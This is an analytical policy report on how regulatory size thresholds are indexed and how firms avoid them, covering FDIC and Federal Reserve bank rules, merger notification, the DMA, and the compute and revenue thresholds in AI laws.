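The cost of compliance is also a reason to index a threshold to prices. If all prices double, the fixed cost in Bradford's model rises from $500,000 to $1 million while the net benefit per dollar of revenue stays the same, so the break-even size doubles from $100 million to $200 million. But much of the fixed cost is pay for accountants and lawyers. Over the past few decades, US wages have risen faster than prices but more slowly than total output, so this argument supports an index somewhere between prices and output.

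Indexing a threshold to nominal GDP keeps it at the same share of the economy. This assumes that a $50 billion bank is less dangerous in a $31 trillion economy than in one half that size. That is plausible for a financial panic, which the government and other banks have to absorb, but less so for a badly run bank that overcharges its customers, since each customer loses the same amount however large the economy is.

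Indexing a threshold to the industry's growth keeps roughly the same share of the industry under the rule. That suits a regulator that wants to cover, say, 90 percent of deposits. But it doesn't account for the industry as a whole becoming more dangerous. If every bank doubles its assets in a lending boom, the threshold doubles too, and the rule covers no additional banks.

The choice makes a large difference over time. Nominal GDP rose 299 percent over three decades, while the consumer price index for wage earners and clerical workers (CPI-W) rose 111 percent, according to the FDIC's final rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*. The table applies those increases to a threshold that starts at $1 billion, assuming steady growth.

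| Year | Indexed to CPI-W | Indexed to nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 10 | $1.28 billion | $1.59 billion |
| 20 | $1.65 billion | $2.52 billion |
| 30 | $2.11 billion | $3.99 billion |

Suppose one bank starts with $700 million in assets and grows as fast as the economy, reaching $2.8 billion after 30 years. It crosses the price-indexed threshold in the 17th year and never crosses the GDP-indexed one. A second bank starts with $1.5 billion and grows only as fast as prices, reaching $3.2 billion. The price-indexed rule always covers it, but the GDP-indexed rule stops covering it after about 19 years. Both results are defensible, because the first bank has become much larger in real terms and the second has become a smaller part of the economy.

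### Why the FDIC chose consumer prices

The FDIC received more than 100 letters about its proposal, mostly from community banks. Several asked it to use nominal GDP for thresholds based on a bank's assets and to keep CPI-W for those that affect consumers, such as fines. The FDIC agreed that this could have advantages but preferred a single index for all its rules.

Its main argument was that most asset thresholds target banks of a certain size, not of a certain size relative to the economy. A bank that grows in real terms is still growing, even if the economy is growing too. This is a good reason to index the threshold to prices if the original number stood for a real size, but not if it was a rough way to pick out the largest tenth of banks.

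The other objections to GDP are weaker. The FDIC pointed out that statisticians often revise GDP and that it follows the business cycle, so it may not match prices when the economy stagnates during inflation. But nominal GDP includes inflation, so if output shrinks by 1 percent while prices rise by 9 percent, it still rises by about 8 percent. A threshold tied to it would lag prices only slightly. The FTC has used GNP to reset the merger threshold every year since 2005, even though GNP is also revised.

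The FDIC also rejected indexing to the growth of bank assets, because a few very large banks can dominate the total. Suppose the ten largest banks hold 60 percent of all assets and grow by half, while every other bank stays the same size. Industry assets would rise by 30 percent, so a $1 billion threshold would rise to $1.3 billion and release banks whose size had not changed.

Nobody commented on which price index to use. The FDIC considered several indexes and chose CPI-W, largely because people already know it from Social Security benefit adjustments.

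### How the FDIC's formula works

The calculation is simple:

threshold = starting figure × (latest August CPI-W ÷ CPI-W when the rule took effect)

The rule took effect on January 1, 2026. The first adjustment is due on October 1, 2027, and others follow every two years. If prices rise by more than 8 percent in the first 12 months after an adjustment, the FDIC raises the thresholds a year early. Inflation last reached that level in the year to August 2022.

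The FDIC generally rounds the result to two significant digits, so a $1 billion threshold moves in steps of $100 million. If inflation is 2 percent a year, the formula gives $1.04 billion after two years, which rounds back to $1 billion. If each calculation started from the previous rounded figure, the threshold would never move at that inflation rate. The FDIC avoids this by always calculating from the original figure. After four years the formula gives $1.08 billion, which rounds to $1.1 billion, and after 30 years it gives $1.8 billion.

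The fixed starting figure also handles falling prices fairly well. The FDIC does not lower a threshold when prices fall, because that would bring in banks that had not grown, and it does not raise the threshold again until prices pass their earlier peak. If prices rose by 20 percent, fell by 3 percent and then recovered, a $5 billion threshold would go to $6 billion and stay there. California's privacy formula would count the recovery as new inflation, because it adjusts the last figure each time and never lowers it.

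The increase also takes effect even if the FDIC publishes no notice, so the agency cannot miss an adjustment as California did.

The FDIC considered changing each threshold only when inflation had brought it to a preset milestone, so banks would have known the next figure but not when it would apply. The final rule instead fixes the dates of adjustment, and banks learn the figures later. Because the $1 billion threshold is rounded so coarsely, it still moves in steps quite close to preset milestones.

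### An increase well beyond inflation

The rule's largest effect came from a one-time increase in the thresholds for independent audits. The FDIC raised the threshold for annual audits of a bank's accounts from $500 million to $1 billion. It also raised the threshold for reviews of internal controls from $1 billion to $5 billion. Banks above that threshold must also have their managers assess the controls that keep the accounts accurate, and an outside accountant must check that assessment.

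The first change roughly matches inflation since the FDIC set the $500 million figure in 1993. The second far exceeds inflation since 2005, when the $1 billion figure for internal controls was set. Regulators also set a $1 billion threshold under the Community Reinvestment Act that year and have since indexed it to CPI-W. It had reached about $1.6 billion by 2025. Even indexing to nominal GDP would have raised it to only about $2.3 billion.

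The FDIC justified the $5 billion figure by how much of the industry the rule had covered in the past. But "the same coverage" can mean several things, as its numbers show.

| Year and threshold | Banks covered | Share of all banks | Share of bank assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, $500 million | About 1,000 | 7% | 75% |
| 2005, $500 million | More than 1,150 | 13% | About 90% |
| 2005, $1 billion | About 600 | 7% | About 86% |
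| 2025, $1 billion | 1,024 | 23% | About 95% |
| 2025, $5 billion | 297 | 7% | About 89% |

A threshold of $1 billion keeps the number of banks covered at its 1993 level, and $5 billion does the same for the share of banks covered. Keeping the share of assets covered at 75 percent would require a higher threshold still. The thresholds differ because mergers have left fewer, larger banks. The FDIC cited the number of banks to support its audit threshold and the share of banks to support its internal-controls threshold. Any agency that indexes to "the industry" must also choose a measure, and can choose the one that produces the threshold it wants.

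The new $5 billion threshold releases 727 banks from the rules on internal controls. Raising the old $1 billion threshold only for inflation, to $1.6 billion, would have released about 325, fewer than half as many. This estimate is based on the FDIC's counts of 1,024 banks with more than $1 billion in assets and 420 with more than $3 billion, which suggest that about 700 have more than $1.6 billion.

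Many banks wanted higher thresholds. Numerous commenters asked for a $10 billion threshold for internal controls, and some proposed up to $15 billion for audits. Others objected that banks without an independent audit might send regulators unreliable accounts. One commenter warned that many small increases could together loosen protections against risk. The FDIC replied that nothing would change for the largest banks and that about half of the banks already exempt from the audit rule still get audited.

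The $5 billion threshold is now indexed to prices. If prices rise as much in the next 30 years as in the last 30, it will reach about $10.6 billion. With a starting figure of $1.6 billion, it would have reached $3.4 billion.

### Nominal GDP for the largest banks

The Federal Reserve makes eight US banks hold extra capital because their failure could endanger the global financial system. It gives each bank two scores, each of which produces a capital requirement, and the bank must meet the higher one. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the March proposal to change this method, describes it.

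The first score mostly measures a bank's share of worldwide totals, such as the combined assets of large banks, so it works like an industry index. The second score multiplies most of the bank's own dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve calculated from 2012 and 2013 data. It works like a static threshold because inflation raises a bank's score even if nothing else changes.

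The two scores moved in parallel until the end of 2019. Over the next five years, the eight banks' combined second score rose by 18 percent while their first score fell by 3 percent. The Federal Reserve treats the gap of about 20 percentage points as drift. It proposes to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2, then lower them each year in proportion to the rise in a three-year average of nominal GDP. A bank that grows as fast as the economy would keep the same score.

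Suppose a bank has a second score of 290 and grows exactly as fast as the economy for ten years. At the growth rates of the past three decades, the current scoring bands would give these results:

| Coefficients | Score after ten years | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 460 | 2.5% |
| Indexed to CPI-W | 359 | 2.0% |
| Indexed to nominal GDP | 290 | 1.5% |

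The Federal Reserve argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept", so a bank that only keeps up with the economy has not become more dangerous. This is a stronger argument for indexing to GDP than the one for community banks, because the rule is explicitly about damage to the whole financial system. On the same day, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed indexing certain other thresholds in their capital rules to CPI-W.

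The evidence for the one-time cut is less convincing. A gap between the two scores shows that the eight banks grew in dollars while their share of the world total stayed about the same, but it does not show that their risk stayed the same. If all the world's large banks took on more risk together, the first score would not change. The Federal Reserve reasonably attributes much of the growth to the pandemic and the government's response, but larger balance sheets can be dangerous whatever caused them.

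The proposal also asks for comments on using consumer prices instead. This alternative would count all inflation since 2015. Prices rose about 34 percent between December 2015 and December 2024, so the first cut would be larger than under the main proposal. At past growth rates, the GDP version would catch up in about five years and be more generous after that. Counting all GDP growth since 2015 would have led to a larger initial adjustment than either version, at about 62 percent.

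If the index followed GDP down, banks would need more capital in a recession, when raising it is hardest and cutting back on loans does the most harm. The Federal Reserve would therefore make no adjustment when the three-year average shrinks. This exception would rarely apply, since the three-year average kept rising even when nominal GDP fell in 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

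### The banks' case for a catch-up

Banks also want higher thresholds for the four categories set in 2019, which determine how strict their capital and liquidity rules are. Bautzer (2026) reported in June, in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, that banks hoped regulators would tie these thresholds to economic growth. A February *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) argues that growth is pushing firms into stricter categories although their risk relative to the banking system has not meaningfully changed. It proposes a one-time increase to account for growth since 2019, then automatic adjustments.

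The size of that increase would depend heavily on the index. By autumn 2026, prices had risen about 30 percent since the categories began, and total output about 50 percent.

| Threshold set in 2019 | Adjusted for prices | Adjusted for total output |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | About $130 billion | About $150 billion |
| $250 billion | About $325 billion | About $375 billion |
| $700 billion | About $910 billion | About $1.05 trillion |

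But the 2019 categories already included a large increase. If the original $50 billion threshold from 2010 had grown with total output, it would be roughly $110 billion in 2026, and by that measure the $100 billion threshold is only slightly too low. Starting in 2019 treats all of the earlier increase as correct and adds seven years of growth to it. The starting year affects the result here more than the choice between prices and output does.

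### Automatic indexing or periodic review

Indexing makes future thresholds fairly predictable, but it doesn't correct an original figure that was badly chosen. Some commenters told the FDIC that indexing would perpetuate outdated or arbitrary choices. The agency answered that it had also considered each rule's purpose, but for most thresholds it only adjusted the old figure for past inflation and rounded the result.

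Under the same rule, certain banks must disclose large loans to their own executives and directors. In 1979 the FDIC reviewed the dollar limit for disclosure and lowered it from $10 million to $5 million because the higher figure was letting too much go unreported, a conclusion that a formula could not have reached. The FDIC reviewed the limit again in 1997 and kept it.

The new rule raised the limit back to $10 million, which matches inflation since 1997. Counting inflation from 1979 would have given about $22 million. The 1997 review left the limit unchanged, but the FDIC treated it as a decision that $5 million was right in 1997 dollars, which cut the later adjustment by more than half.

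The main trouble with reviews is that agencies put them off. When the Federal Reserve set its capital coefficients in 2015, it said it would reevaluate its method periodically, but it had not changed the coefficients by the time of the 2026 proposal. Reviews also attract mostly advice to raise the threshold. Among the letters that suggested a different audit threshold, one proposed $750 million, but many proposed between $2 billion and $10 billion. Banks know exactly how much they would save under a higher threshold, while the cost of a weaker rule falls on depositors and the insurance fund, years later if at all.

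The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said in 2024 that regulators must revisit fixed thresholds as needed, with "flexibility in both directions", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). But she expected growth and inflation to leave thresholds too low over time, and reviews based on that expectation are unlikely to lower many of them.

An agency can index a threshold to inflation and also review the base figure every few years, using evidence about what happened to the firms it released from the rule. One commenter asked the FDIC to monitor and report on the effects of its increases so that it could correct them, but the FDIC did not adopt the suggestion.

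Indexing only some thresholds can also make related rules inconsistent. People convicted of certain crimes of dishonesty need the FDIC's consent to work at a bank, but there are exceptions for minor offenses. The FDIC raised the limit for a small theft from $1,000 to $1,225 and indexed it. Congress set the limit for writing bad checks at $2,000 by statute, so the FDIC cannot change it. If inflation continues at its average rate of the past 30 years, the theft limit will pass $2,000 in about 20 years. Someone who stole $2,050 worth of goods could then qualify for an exception, while someone who wrote $2,050 in bad checks could not.

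The interval between adjustments matters too. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the FDIC's two-year schedule raises a threshold by about 5 percent at a time. A five-year schedule tied to GDP would raise it by about 26 percent if GDP grows as it has over the past three decades. A bank with $98 billion in assets a year before such an update would take on stricter rules if it crossed $100 billion now, but if it waited a year, the threshold would be about $126 billion. Large, scheduled increases therefore give banks another reason to delay growth. Before each increase, banks that have merely kept pace with the economy would also cross the line, which indexing is meant to prevent.

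### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The FDIC's rule is in force, and the agency has called it the first stage of a longer review of its thresholds. The FDIC cannot index thresholds that Congress wrote into law, such as the $250 billion threshold for certain stress tests.

The Federal Reserve had not yet adopted its new capital scores, but Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected it to finalize them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She said it was still developing a separate proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations and index them every five years. Some of those thresholds have not changed in four decades, which she said burdens small banks most.

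Bowman has leaned toward GDP. In January she called it "a simple solution" because it includes both inflation and economic growth, Banking Dive reported. In June she told lawmakers that the Fed was updating its thresholds to reflect both, according to *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says* (Roland, 2026). In an October speech she described the five-year adjustments the same way, according to Wallstreetcn's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛* (杨).

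If the Federal Reserve chooses GDP, banks will face two official measures of growth. If an FDIC threshold and a Federal Reserve threshold both started at $5 billion, 30 years of growth at past rates would raise the FDIC's to about $10.6 billion and the Federal Reserve's to about $20 billion. Each might be right for its purpose, but a bank with $15 billion would count as large under the FDIC's threshold and small under the Federal Reserve's.

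Congress could settle the question by writing an index into law. In January, French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and Representative Andy Barr proposed a package that would tie asset thresholds to nominal GDP, Banking Dive reported. By late February the committee had also approved a bill, H.R. 6553, that would automatically index the thresholds for the 2019 categories. Neither appears to have become law. Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

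## Which safeguards against avoidance have worked?

The safeguards with the best evidence change how regulators measure size, either by averaging it over time or by using records that companies keep for other purposes. A US rule against structuring deals to avoid a filing has led to penalties in a few blatant cases, but it doesn't cover a deal whose real value is below the threshold. The EU and several of its members let regulators act on companies or mergers below the usual thresholds. These powers close more gaps but make the law less predictable, and in 2024 the EU's highest court limited one of them for that reason.

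### Counting affiliates together

An affiliate rule adds up the sizes of companies under common control, so an owner can't halve a company's measured size by splitting it in two. The HSR Act does this through the "ultimate parent", the company or individual at the top of a chain of control. According to Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026), two purchases from the same parent count together if each gives the buyer voting shares or assets.

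How well these rules work depends on how they define control. In September and October 1987, when the notification threshold was $15 million, the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, a US chemical and construction company. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions. None of the three held half of the partnership, so it had no parent under the rules. Because it was new, it also had no balance sheet to count toward the company-size test. The partnership bought more than $15 million of Koppers shares without notifying anyone.

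Beazer did file before its later takeover bid, then bought out its partners on terms they had agreed in advance. The government sued, and in 1992 Beazer agreed to pay $760,000, according to HSF Kramer.

The agencies had to argue that the partnership was a sham because the affiliate rule did not cover it. HSF Kramer thinks a similar structure would be legal if it were permanent. Suppose two investors each hold 49 percent of a new company, an unrelated party holds the other 2 percent, and nobody plans to buy that party out. The new company would have no parent, so it could make a medium-sized purchase without notifying the agencies.

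The evidence for affiliate rules is indirect. Banking groups near $10 billion in total assets, whose banks are counted together, mostly limited that total or merged. Private-equity funds, which the HSR Act counts separately, report far fewer deals than other buyers at the same price. Both patterns suggest that a broad definition of control works better, but neither shows how much splitting such a definition would prevent.

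### Disregarding deals designed to avoid a filing

Under the merger regulations (16 CFR 801.90), the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) involves the sale of five store companies, one a day on successive days, for $12 million each. Each sale is below the $50 million base threshold, but buying all five at once would cost $60 million and require notice.

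The largest penalty so far came in July 2026. Two years earlier, Edwards Lifesciences had bought JC Medical, which was testing a replacement heart valve, from Genesis MedTech. Edwards paid $115 million, with possible later payments, when the threshold was $119.5 million. It also invested $25 million in Genesis through non-voting shares, which do not count toward the threshold. The FTC alleged that the investment was part of the price, which would bring the total to $140 million.

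Cooley reports that after Edwards raised a concern about notification, JC Medical's chief executive suggested the side investment to close the gap in price. An unusually frank Edwards email described the structure as intentionally below the threshold. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, though both deny breaking the law.

By Cooley's count, only one other case this century has led to penalties under the rule. It involved Canon's purchase of a medical business from Toshiba for about $6 billion in 2016. Toshiba needed to record the sale before its financial year ended, so the companies placed the business's voting shares in a shell company for $900, while Canon paid nearly the full price for options and a single nonvoting share. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty in 2019.

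Two cases in 25 years are few, given the 40 percent excess of deals just below the threshold. The FTC also seems to have learned about the Edwards structure by luck. Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor at almost the same time, and Cooley believes the case grew out of the FTC's investigation of that second deal. When a company makes only one purchase, there is no second deal whose investigation could lead the FTC to the first.

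The $12 million penalty was about 16 percent of the roughly $77 million the government could have sought. An in-depth review costs $2 million to $9 million, so for a company that expects one, the penalty outweighs the savings from evasion only if the chance of getting caught is above 17 percent for a $2 million review, or 75 percent for a $9 million review. This calculation excludes the value of closing sooner, which makes evasion more tempting, and the legal costs and bad publicity of a lawsuit, which make it less so.

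Rule 801.90 also has a limit that better enforcement would not remove. The FTC explained after the Canon case that the rule only identifies which transaction to test against the thresholds. If the real transaction is below the thresholds, the companies have not broken the rule, even if they wanted to avoid review. The seller of a company worth $140 million can therefore accept $133 million and close without notice, as long as the seller does not take the other $7 million under another name.

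HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 should not normally cover reverse acquihires such as Nvidia's deal with Groq, because the license and the hiring are what they appear to be, with no hidden agent and no later step that completes a purchase. The argument fails if the license is exclusive in practice, for example because the startup dissolves soon after granting it. Otherwise, to cover these deals, the agencies probably need the new rules they are considering rather than an anti-avoidance rule.

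### Averaging over time

When a regulator measures size on one known date, companies have an incentive to be smaller on that date. The clearest evidence comes from the scores that determine how much extra capital the world's most important banks must hold. Most parts of the score use a bank's positions on December 31.

A bank that scores 430 points on the international scale needs extra capital equal to 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 2 percent just below that score. Suppose a bank scores 432 and has the same share of the world total for every item in the score. One item, with a weight of 6.67 percent, is the face value of derivatives that banks trade directly with each other. Cutting those derivatives by 10 percent for a few days lowers the bank's score by about 3 points, to 429. If the bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it then needs $5 billion less capital.

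*Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tested whether banks cut their derivatives at year-end to lower their scores, using data on 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. Derivatives might shrink every December simply because customers are on holiday, so the study compared banks close to a boundary in the scoring system, which could save a lot of capital, with banks further away. The two groups behaved similarly before the capital rule took effect in 2016. Afterward, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives much more at year-end.

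The rule accounted for about half of the year-end drop in these derivatives, or €30 trillion in face value. That is about 5 percent of the world total, although banks stand to gain or lose much less than the face value. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later summary by the same economists, puts the share at 3 to 5 percent. The economists found a similar but less reliable pattern in repo, which is short-term lending backed by securities.

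Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior*, found that the most important banks cut certain exposures at year-end, and increased them again in January, about twice as strongly as other large banks. But the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, argues in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that US data from 2018 to 2023 do not clearly show systematic window-dressing. Those years all come after the capital rule began, so the data lack the before-and-after comparison that makes the international evidence persuasive.

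Averaging makes a brief cut much less useful. The table shows the measured size of a bank that holds a €100 billion position all year, except for five business days when it holds €90 billion. In the last column, the bank repeats the cut at the end of every quarter.

| How the regulator measures the position | One cut, in December | A cut every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 only | €90 billion | €90 billion |
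| Average of four quarter-ends | €97.5 billion | €90 billion |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €99.2 billion | €96.7 billion |
| Average of all business days | €99.8 billion | €99.2 billion |

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to replace the December 31 figures for the eight US banks with averages over the year. The banks would average daily figures for derivatives and other positions they can change quickly, and monthly figures for positions that are harder to value or adjust. They already keep daily data on many of the positions they can change quickly, so the extra cost should be small. Other large banks would average four quarter-end figures. They could still lower that average by cutting positions at the end of each quarter, but they have less to gain because the score does not set their capital requirements.

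The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise the banks' scores by only 2 to 3 percent, so the typical US bank looks only slightly safer in December than it is. But a small difference can keep a bank below a nearby boundary, and the Federal Reserve has found that scores on its own scale tend to be just below the boundaries, especially at year-end.

It would also shrink the step at each of those boundaries, from 0.5 percentage points of capital for every 100 score points to 0.1 for every 20. Dropping just below a boundary would save a bank a fifth as much capital. But more banks would be near a boundary at any time, and a large cut in the score would still save as much capital as before. Narrower steps make the score fairer to banks near a boundary, while averaging does more to stop temporary cuts in the score.

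Earlier experience with another rule, the leverage ratio, suggests that averaging helps prevent avoidance. The ratio limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. Some countries required banks to calculate it from daily averages, while the EU let them use quarter-end positions. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence because the banks operated in the same markets under different counting rules.

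The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, said in 2024 that it saw benefits in using daily averages for the capital score too. It adopted final measures against window-dressing in October 2026 (Basel Committee (2026)). With averaging, a bank could still lower its score by keeping a position small all year, but it would then really be smaller. However, an average reacts slowly to growth, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

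### Who should do the counting?

French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including profit-sharing and a works council with wider powers. For years, economists saw far more firms with 49 employees than with 50 and concluded that the law stopped firms from hiring. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

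In 2022 the economists Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared two sources for the number of employees at each firm. The spike at 49 was large in the figures firms reported on their tax returns, but much smaller in figures calculated from the payroll records they send to the social security system. Many firms near the threshold seem to have reported fewer employees than they had and kept hiring. If so, the rules hold back growth less than economists had thought, but more workers miss out on their legal rights.

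The two sources' definitions of an employee differ slightly. Legal headcounts, for example, leave out apprentices and treat part-time staff differently. This could blur a real spike at 49 in the payroll data and make the spike look like misreporting. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the source of the number matters, but weaker evidence about how many firms lied.

A regulator gets a more reliable count when the company needs the number to be right for some other reason. A payroll record is harder to falsify because an employee left off it would lose pension and health contributions, and might complain. The same is true of banks' daily trading records. Website visitor counts have no such check, which helps explain the disputes over user numbers under the DSA.

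France changed its counting rules in 2020. Many duties now begin only after a firm's annual average has been at least 50 employees for five years in a row, and one year below 50 restarts the count. This protects firms that grow briefly, but it also lets a firm avoid the duties indefinitely by falling, or appearing to fall, below 50 once every five years.

### Combining tests with a power to designate

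The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest technology companies treat their customers and rivals. It applies to "gatekeepers", and the law presumes that a company is one if it passes three tests:

- **Financial size.** It had at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year. It must also offer the same service in at least three EU countries.
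- **Users.** That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Duration.** It has met the user test in each of the past three years.

The financial test is hard to avoid because a company can meet it through either turnover or market value. A company might book its European sales elsewhere, but it will not reduce its own market value to escape regulation. Requiring three years of high user numbers keeps companies that grow only briefly from being covered, but it also delays coverage of those that grow fast and stay large.

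Meeting the thresholds creates only a presumption that a service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and the company can try to rebut it. In 2023 the European Commission accepted such rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, all of which had enough users to meet the thresholds. The Commission can also investigate and designate a company whose service falls below them. It did so in 2024 for the iPad's operating system, which had slightly too few ordinary users but eleven times the required number of business users.

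Another article forbids companies to split up their services to get under the thresholds. The Commission can also prevent this through how it defines a service. Apple argued in 2023 that its Safari browser was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only one had enough users to meet the thresholds, but the Commission treated them as one.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, brought the first major court challenge. Its turnover in the EU was low, but it met the financial test through its market value. It argued that most of that value came from China and so did not show a significant effect on Europe. It also said that TikTok's users often used other social networks, and that Meta and Google had successfully copied its short-video format.

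The EU's General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2024). It reasoned that ByteDance's value and its many European users reflected its ability to make money from those users later. It also noted that TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook in a few years and had kept growing after the competing products appeared. The court found some errors in the Commission's analysis but said they did not affect the result. ByteDance appealed.

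The ruling shows that a company that meets the thresholds needs strong evidence to avoid designation, which limits the delay that a right to rebut can cause. ByteDance also had to comply while it sued, because the court had refused to suspend the designation, although it agreed to a faster trial (Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*). It is less clear whether the design prevents gaming, because too few companies are near the thresholds to test whether they cluster just below them. The best evidence is a handful of decisions in which companies tried to avoid designation and failed.

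### Reaching mergers below the threshold

Most European merger laws base review on the merging companies' turnover, so the purchase of a valuable startup with few sales can escape it. When Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp in 2014, the deal did not meet the EU's turnover test. The Commission reviewed it only because three countries' merger laws covered it and Facebook asked for a single EU review.

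In 2017, Germany and Austria added merger tests based on the purchase price. A merger may now need approval if the price is above €400 million (Germany) or €200 million (Austria), even if the target has little turnover. The target must also have significant activity in the country, and the companies must meet some other turnover tests.

The German law defines the price as everything of monetary value that the seller receives in connection with the merger, plus any debts the buyer takes over. Under a similar definition, the $25 million that Edwards invested in Genesis would probably have counted without proof of a motive. A broad definition of what to count is therefore an easier safeguard to enforce than a rule about intentions.

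In 2021 an Austrian court fined Facebook €9.6 million for failing to notify its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. The case shows that the test can reach a deal with very little local turnover, but it doesn't show how many harmful mergers the test prevents. The American evidence suggests that companies would also price some deals just below such a threshold. Both figures are also fixed, so their real value can drift over time.

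A call-in power lets a regulator demand notice of a merger that falls below the thresholds. In the UK, companies never have to notify ordinary mergers, but the competition authority can investigate one if the companies together supply a large enough share of some product. It used this power to make Facebook sell Giphy.

The European Commission tried to obtain a similar power without new legislation. In 2020 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests. Grail had no sales in Europe, and no EU country could review the deal under its own merger law. The Commission still encouraged national authorities to refer the deal to it, and France did, joined by five other countries. The Commission banned the merger in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for closing it without permission.

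In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot refer a merger to the European Commission if it has no power to review the merger itself. The court stressed that companies must be able to tell easily whether they need approval, and that turnover thresholds exist partly for that purpose. If those thresholds miss important mergers, lawmakers can change them. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already separated from Grail.

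The ruling did not change national call-in powers, so countries can still refer mergers they call in to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a startup whose software helps companies share AI chips. The Commission approved the deal within months, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Italy's authority can call in a merger only within six months of closing, and only if it sees a concrete risk to competition and at least one measure of the companies' turnover is high.

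### The cost of discretion

Discretion costs companies money even when regulators never use it, because every company near the threshold has to consider whether they might. If a country has 1,000 small mergers a year, and a new power to call in mergers for review adds $50,000 in legal advice and delay to each, the total is $50 million a year. If ten of those mergers would do serious harm, the power has to prevent an average of $5 million of harm from each of the ten to break even, or $10 million from each one regulators find if they find only half.

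Harm on that scale is plausible. Wollmann estimated that, for dialysis mergers alone, the benefit of a clear duty to notify, under which companies know what to file, was $2.1 billion over about two decades. The estimate does not cover the benefit of a call-in power.

US agencies' plans to widen merger notification cover licenses, hiring and convertible securities, which a buyer can later exchange for shares (FTC 2026). The technology trade group CCIA (2026) responds that predictability is essential to competition and innovation, and asks the agencies to show that their existing powers are not enough. That request is reasonable for a rule that would cover thousands of ordinary deals. It is less convincing as a defense of the current rule, since companies already pay lawyers to work out how close a deal can come to requiring notification.

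Giving officials discretion can also lead to long litigation. Illumina and the Commission spent more than three years on a case that ended because the Commission had no power to bring it. Discretion can also produce uneven treatment. The Commission designated TikTok under the DMA but not Gmail. The court rejected ByteDance's claim of unequal treatment, but a rule with no exceptions would have left less basis for the claim. Companies also have more reason to lobby officials who decide each case.

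The harm from an easily avoided threshold is harder to see because it falls on people who do not know about it, such as a dialysis patient whose clinic lost its only competitor. The harm can also fall unevenly. One study that Naylor and colleagues cite estimates that, by shrinking at year-end, up to 13 EU banks faced lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, including three that avoided the top category altogether. Because the scores are relative, banks that could not shrink in December looked riskier.

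The choice of safeguard should depend partly on how many companies a rule covers. The Commission can study a handful of gatekeepers one by one, but the US agencies receive about 2,000 merger notices a year and could not also examine the purpose of every deal below the threshold. For them, averaging, broad definitions and reliable records take less work because they apply to everyone automatically.

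Regulators can also use their discretion only on companies that have given them a reason to. Under the proposed Edwards settlement, the company must give the FTC 30 days' notice before it buys any stake, at any price, in another company that sells or is testing the same type of heart valve in the United States. This requirement lasts five years and applies only to Edwards.

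## What have AI laws taken from these regimes, and how far does the comparison hold?

Drafters of AI laws have rarely said where their size tests came from. The clearest borrowing is in the EU's AI Act, which repeats a number and some wording from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). US state laws use a revenue test that resembles the one in California's privacy law, but no drafter seems to have credited that law. The older regimes are a good guide to some problems that AI laws will have, especially delays in measuring size, but a poor guide to indexing, because leading AI developers can grow far faster than prices or the economy.

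### The size tests

The main AI laws start with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Three US states set it at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25, a tenth as many.

The states define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model above the threshold. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue also exceeds a set amount, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

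| Law | Size test | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for most duties, also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | A state agency recommends changes every year; the legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Static |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Materially the same | Static |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk; the European Commission can also designate models below that | The Commission can amend the threshold |

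California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. SB 53 directs it to favor definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Such definitions would be harder to game. But the department can only recommend changes, and one that the legislature passed in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due.

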